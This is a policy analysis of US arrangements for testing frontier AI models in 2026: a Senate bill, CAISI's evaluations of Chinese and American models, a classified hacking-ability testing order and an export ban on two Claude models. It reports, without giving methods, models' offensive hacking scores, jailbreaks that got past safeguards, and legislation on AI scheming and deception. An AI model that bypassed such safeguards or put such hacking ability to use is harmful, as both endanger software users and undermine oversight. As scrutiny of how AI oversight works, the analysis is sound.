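The department also has little experience of regulating software. It sets efficiency standards for household appliances, but a refrigerator does not change after its test, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks. The bill does not state when an updated model would need testing again. The department's inexperience would matter much more later if the Secretary's plan led to a licensing system and Congress kept it in the department, because the testing programme has no pass mark to enforce.

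A more serious problem is that the department is an enthusiastic user of AI. Its Genesis Mission joins its supercomputers, scientific data and AI in a single system to speed up research, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The White House planned to put $5 billion into the mission across many agencies, and the department selected 278 projects for it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Officials who depend on a company's model for their flagship programme may be reluctant to report that the model is dangerous. They may also be tempted to do their own research with the weights they collect for testing.

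The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress, persuaded that the two jobs conflicted, split it up. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and much of the rest went to a body that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. S. 2938 would combine promotion and oversight again, this time for AI. But the department, as a heavy user of AI, has its own reasons to want to know about faults, and third-party assessments could provide a check if they proved feasible.

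Congress has since made the weapons laboratories harder for such a programme to use. Under AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, now in force, NNSA may spend its AI money only on its own nuclear security missions. Its laboratories may still support other national security AI work, but the explicit exception is for customers outside the Department of Energy that pay the full cost. On a plain reading, the Commerce Department could hire Los Alamos to study a model's hacking ability more easily than the Energy Department's own testing programme could. S. 2938 might override this as the later law, and the department has other laboratories with large computers. But the programme would have to pay for their work, and as Coyle noted, the bill provides no new funding.

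On balance, the department looks like the best available tester for nuclear risk and a doubtful home for everything else in the bill.

### Other bills that rely on the department

The 2024 bill would have given the department a much larger budget, authorising $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly for building and using AI. It included a programme to evaluate AI risks, which it listed more precisely than S. 2938 did. The list covered nuclear, chemical and biological threats, malware, deception of human operators, and the generation of information at a given level of classification. The bill gave the department no power over companies, so developers would not have had to submit their models. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) entry lists the bill as defunct.

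The TEST AI Act of 2023 would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, coordinate with the Energy Department on shared testbeds, classified where necessary, according to a summary from Senator Luján's office. The institute would have contributed its experience in managing AI risk, and the Energy Department its computers and technical staff. This would have filled some of the gaps in the Energy Department's expertise, but the summary doesn't mention any requirement for companies to take part.

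A newer House bill would also make testing mandatory, but NNSA would test advanced models only for nuclear risks. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, in July 2026. KSL reported that the incidents it covers include producing Restricted Data, helping someone acquire a nuclear weapon unlawfully, and scheming related to weapons or nuclear facilities. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

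Her office also described the act as applying only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. That threshold would exempt a start-up that modifies someone else's model and a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The ATOMIC Act fits the department's expertise far better than S. 2938 does, but it does not cover hacking, biological weapons or most dangerous behaviour.

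### Where the bill stands in December 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, endorsed it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it. Blackburn also copied the programme, the ban and the fine almost word for word into a much larger draft of her own, whose title abbreviates to TRUMP AMERICA AI. By June the committee had taken no action on S. 2938, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* page.

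In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the dangers of their companies' products, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax. S. 2938 would require a member of his cabinet to report to Congress on that risk. By the end of the month, wider Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

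The committee appears not to have acted since. Attention has moved to three newer bills that would instead put a regulator in the Commerce Department, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December. S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

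## The Commerce Department's testing agreements with AI companies

The US government has been testing unreleased models since 2024 under voluntary agreements between AI companies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. S. 2938 would instead require developers to submit their models. According to MeriTalk, the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that they covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks.

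The institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. UK AISI had posted the findings on both models by 18 December 2024, four months before the deadline in the October 2024 memorandum.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. It later renegotiated both agreements to fit his instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither CAISI nor the companies appear to have disclosed which terms changed.

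On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers, which did not include Meta. The Anthropic agreement had remained in place despite the President's February order to stop using the company's technology.

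### How a test runs

The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release and do research with the developer. CAISI has not published a step-by-step account of a recent pre-release test, but its reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison and explain how it ran the models.

For these comparisons, CAISI sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it did not need copies of their weights. But this method sends the test questions outside the government's own computers, and a private test loses much of its value if a developer sees it and trains on it.

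Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Commercial models are typically trained to refuse some requests, while separate software, such as a classifier, blocks others. When CAISI measured American models' abilities in July 2026, that software was off but the trained refusals were in place, so refusals may still have lowered the scores.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such tests. No public rule sets out when a test must be run in a classified setting, though any test with classified questions or answers would have to be.

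CAISI's staff know how to test models but cannot be experts on every weapon, so they draw on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Specialists from across government can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A biologist, for instance, could judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct. CAISI has not disclosed how many evaluations outside specialists joined or whether their advice changed any conclusions.

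CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". OpenAI, for example, said its work with NIST gave it insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. It has since extended the partnership to red teaming of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

### What is known of the 40 evaluations

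By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. NIST did not list the models, the subjects or the results. It also did not explain what counts as one evaluation, so three tests of one model might count as one evaluation or three.

At least five reports were public by then. Two were the 2024 joint reports on Claude and o1. The other three covered Chinese models: a September 2025 NIST report on several DeepSeek models, a CAISI report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and a CAISI report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It is unclear whether the total of 40 includes the Chinese models, since their developers had no agreement with CAISI.

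NIST's list of CAISI publications includes no report devoted to an American model since the institute became CAISI. One likely reason is that CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission, whereas an American developer embarrassed by a report could stop cooperating. CAISI's priorities may also play a part. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China. None of the five was finding dangers in American models, though "secure deployment" could include that.

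CAISI's reports on Chinese models also include scores for American models. One report, for example, includes a measurement of Claude's hacking ability without its outer safeguards.

### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

The fullest recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

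CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then gave GLM-5.2 and several American models the same tests. The table shows their percentage scores on four of those tests.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
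| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test CAISI wrote and has kept private. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but by 36 on PortBench. The tests differ in other ways too, but one would expect a gap like this if a model had seen public test questions during training. This is a good argument for having a government tester that keeps some of its questions private.

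To combine many tests into one score, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It scales abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

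The method can compare models that took different tests, but it treats ability as a single quantity. A model that is very good at finding flaws and very bad at exploiting them could get the same score as one that is mediocre at both.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build attacks step by step but stated no malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. These results matter less for an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, as CAISI acknowledged.

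The report has several limits. CAISI's biological test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it gives no estimate of uplift. CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per ExploitBench task, but an attacker with more money could use more. CAISI did not test for nuclear or chemical knowledge or run dangerous-behaviour evaluations.

The scores also vary with the test setup by more than the published margins of error suggest. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same test. The two institutes gave no reason for the difference. It is too small to change the ranking, but it could matter if a regulator set a threshold at, say, 23%.

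The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that a percentage score may reveal little about danger. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot AI model, scored 32% on ExploitBench by completing the earlier stages of attacks. It did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in about 20. Yet in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

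### The case for and against voluntary testing

CAISI cannot compel developers to cooperate, so a developer can decline to sign an agreement, offer access for only a few days, or release a model despite a bad result. The agreements do not appear to be public, and CAISI has published no rule on how long it may keep a copy of a model or the records of a test. A developer can cut off testers' access to a model on a cloud service, but it cannot do the same for a copy on a classified government machine, so a written time limit would matter most for those copies.

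The center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic took in that much roughly every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. CAISI has lost staff and struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

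Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes". It cited Burns's removal, a halt to publication in June, and the Commerce Department's unexplained deletion in May of a web page on the new agreements. These events are good evidence that the White House can sideline CAISI, but weaker evidence that its tests have no effect on developers, since any improvements would mostly happen out of public view. OpenAI's account suggests that at least one company has learned something useful from the tests, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

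Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. The first agreements came ten months after President Biden's order of October 2023, and CAISI then completed more than 40 evaluations in 21 months. S. 2938, by comparison, has spent 14 months in committee. A willing developer can also explain how to get the best performance from its model, which is hard to require by statute. Testers who run a model badly will underestimate its capabilities. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for this work and praised its voluntary basis.

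That strongly supports having started with voluntary agreements, but it supports relying on them permanently less strongly, because companies cooperate most readily when testing places little burden on them. There has not yet been a public case in which CAISI found a serious danger shortly before a profitable release and the developer disagreed.

### CAISI's role since June 2026

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order gave the NSA the leading role in classified tests of hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the two agencies work together and to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open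 findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The pause in publishing was either short or limited to some reports. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of the newer GLM-5.3 on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). ABC News therefore overstated the pause when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI has still not published a report devoted to an American model.

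CAISI has kept a substantial role. It still tests models for hacking ability in unclassified settings, and its July reports include American models with their outer safeguards off, which suggests that developers were still cooperating after the order. It also has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The size of that part is hard to judge because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

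The center's independence is less secure. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser and cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the center were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the President will bring the center money and influence. Both could happen, and because so few results are public, outsiders would struggle to detect a softened finding.

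The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration renamed it after an order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. Under its new name, the center has published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It has also published a draft on how to measure uplift, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

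## The 2026 order for classified testing of hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic held it back from the public because it feared that attackers would exploit such flaws faster than software makers could repair them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported that Anthropic gave the model to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could start repairs. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reported that Anthropic expected comparable tools to be widely available within six to 24 months. OpenAI soon announced models with similar abilities.

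The US government had no settled procedure for such a model. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in late April the NSA and CAISI had access to it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, did not. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analyses, said Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber led an administration that had resisted almost any check on AI to change course.

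An early draft of the resulting order gave the government 90 days with a new model. President Trump called off the signing in May, hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the cut let companies take part "without delaying new model releases".

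### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order defines neither phrase and, unlike President Biden's 2023 order and S. 2938, sets no figure for training compute. Measuring hacking ability directly is better in principle, because it can catch a small model that is dangerous and pass over a large one that is not. But a developer cannot look up whether its model qualifies. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive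 Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public.

The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to choosing the threshold, and the order does not specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Most commentators assume the Director does both, which is the natural reading because the order assigns the second decision to nobody else. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored.

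Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and limit how officials use the model
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

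The 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, although some news reports said they end at the public release. If a developer gives its partners the model a month before the public, the government could have it two months before the public. The order sets 30 days as a maximum but sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply.

Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as authority to impose such a requirement or block a release, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Later in June they used export controls against two Claude models, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, now calls the whole arrangement de facto licensing.

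### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose a company is finishing a closed model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. In the table, "secret" means the government has the information and withholds it. "Unknown" means outsiders cannot tell whether officials have settled the matter.

| Step | Public | Secret | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
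| The company asks whether Heron is covered | Developers may ask while a model is in development | The framework's procedure for asking | How long an answer takes |
| The government runs its tests | They measure hacking ability | The tasks and the scoring | Whether testers get a version with reduced safeguards |
| The NSA Director decides | Whom the Director must consult | The threshold | Whether the company sees the score or can dispute it |
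| The company gives access, from 30 January at the earliest | The 30-day limit | The terms on use and confidentiality | Which agencies use Heron, and whether any keeps a copy |
| The company and the government choose partners | The purpose of early access | The partners cleared so far | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| The company releases Heron | The order requires no permit | | What officials do if they think Heron is too dangerous |

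The company has to plan its launch without knowing the threshold. If it guesses that Heron falls below the threshold and stays out of the programme, the NSA could still buy access to the model after its public release and test it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, complained, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the order's text, but the label doesn't require a developer to do anything. It would do harm mainly if officials made it public or another agency used it as grounds for action under a different law.

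### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished the framework on time. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but had apparently not seen the final version. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that these companies and Meta were still waiting for details.

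Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August, in a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House would not publish the document, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries in the industry that companies left out of the briefing had little basis for deciding whether to join. This is an odd handicap for a voluntary programme, whose coverage depends on how many developers opt in. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start.

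The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. The AI critic Gary Marcus posted samples in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), and officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved in the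 discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release 30 further records, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list of withheld records that the government had to provide. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, but officials may have classified the document later, or only parts of it, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November.

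The list also contains the best public evidence that the programme is operating. Twenty-eight of the records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. So officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and had treated at least one model as covered. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists. This suggests developers propose their own customers and officials approve or reject them, which would favour organisations that already buy from a leading developer over those that do not, such as a rural hospital.

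### The NSA as tester and user

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that "we want access to all the models." He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running it inside a government system, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. His remark may therefore not have been about the pre-release programme.

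The ambiguity matters because the NSA wants these models for its own work. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

This experience is a good reason to give the NSA the job. Its staff know what skilled attackers can do and what attackers find difficult, so they can write harder and more realistic tests than an agency that only defends. They also have security clearances and secure computers.

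It also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose Heron, during its 30 days with the government, finds a serious flaw in a common make of router. Everyone who owns the router is safer if the manufacturer hears about it at once, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw for spying. The US government has an interagency procedure for making that choice, but nobody outside the programme knows whether it applies to flaws found by a developer's unreleased model. Section 2 of the order favours disclosure, because it creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The terms limiting what officials may do with a borrowed model could settle the question, but they are part of the unpublished framework.

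### One agency to set the standard and apply it

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy paper by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists (9 October 2026), objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility because nobody outside the scheme has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The Director must consult other officials but is free to ignore them, so they are a partial check at best.

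Mistakes about whether a model meets the NSA's threshold are likely enough to worry about. CAISI's two published scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed by a few points, which outsiders could see. If a similar difference put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, only the NSA could notice.

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as independent assessors. The paper names four candidates:

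- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model is covered. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, works in the same way, with outside assessors examining a service before officials authorise it.

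The proposal would help catch honest errors, because a centre could rerun the tests and investigate any difference in the scores. It deals less well with the NSA's conflict of interest, because the centres are independent of AI companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. A centre that gets most of its income from the department may hesitate to accuse one of its agencies of manipulating a standard.

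Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable. Time could be harder to find than money in a 30-day window. A centre could save time by checking the benchmark and threshold once, and again whenever the NSA changed them, rather than re-examining every model.

The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This looks like the easier reform. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that, for example, a company must operate a power grid or maintain widely used software. With such a rule, a company that officials had passed over could ask for a reason.

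Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a bigger change. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to write the hardest tests, but it could make the final decision instead of leaving it to an agency that wants to use the models.

### The administration's reasons

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the approach at a security conference on 4 August, the day of the company briefing. Nextgov reported in *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) that he argued a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of being finished. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

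The point about speed is somewhat persuasive. Mythos Preview was the only model of its kind in April, but several developers had similar ones by August, so a statute written around it might have been out of date before it took effect. However, the need for rules that can change quickly does not explain the secrecy, because officials could revise a seven-page document just as quickly if it were public.

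The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. Secrecy may be meant to stop developers from training on the tasks and to keep attackers from learning which kinds of intrusion the best models can carry out. Neither concern obviously applies to the procedure for submitting a model.

The administration can also argue that it doesn't need to compel companies because they already cooperate. OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini. Both did so before the framework existed, but soon after the government had effectively taken two of Anthropic's models off the market, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of goodwill.

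Senator Hawley responded to the order by calling for his own bill, S. 2938, which would make testing mandatory, as Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warned that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target, and noted that the order provides no new funding.

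### What the order leaves out

Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. A model that gave a novice real help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. A tendency to deceive or disobey would not make a model covered either.

Three days after signing the order, Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum that had divided testing for different kinds of weapons among agencies. Testing models for biological and chemical risks before release now depends mainly on CAISI's voluntary agreements, and nuclear testing depends on whatever arrangements NNSA still has, unless the classified annex to the memorandum's replacement reassigns this work.

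The gap may be smaller in practice. A model that excels at hacking will often know a lot of biology too, and the order does not limit what the government may test during its 30 days. Agencies with other expertise could examine the model during that time, if the framework allows it.

The programme also excludes open-weight models, although the order has no such exception. The White House told developers about the exclusion on 4 August, the same day that Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to be preferred "by planet Earth". Trusted partners could still benefit from early access to such a model, and the case for early testing is unusually strong for hacking ability. If officials find a danger in Heron after its release, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

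## The export ban on two Claude models in June 2026

Executive Order 14409 made testing voluntary, and its testing section authorised no licences. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which customers were already using. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, reported that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial model in wide public use.

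### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

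Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the Thursday evening. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to do some security work that the safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a specific export now needs a licence. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

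Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The ban took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Customers had lost access by about 10 pm.

The letter gave only a general reason. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He did not explain what such users could do with them, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

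### Two accounts of the same Friday

The government blamed the ban on Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that weekend that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official on the company's "recklessness". Another source told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

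Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that Friday, called the action a misunderstanding. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that no safeguard in the industry can withstand every jailbreak, so developers could hardly release anything if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

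Both sides agree that Amazon found a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic considered it minor and left the model running. They disagree about how much warning the company had, and no public record settles the question. Officials said they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, which would mean it had a fair chance to act and declined. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not describe the threat. The source also said that Amodei spoke to officials only after they had told the company that export rules were coming.

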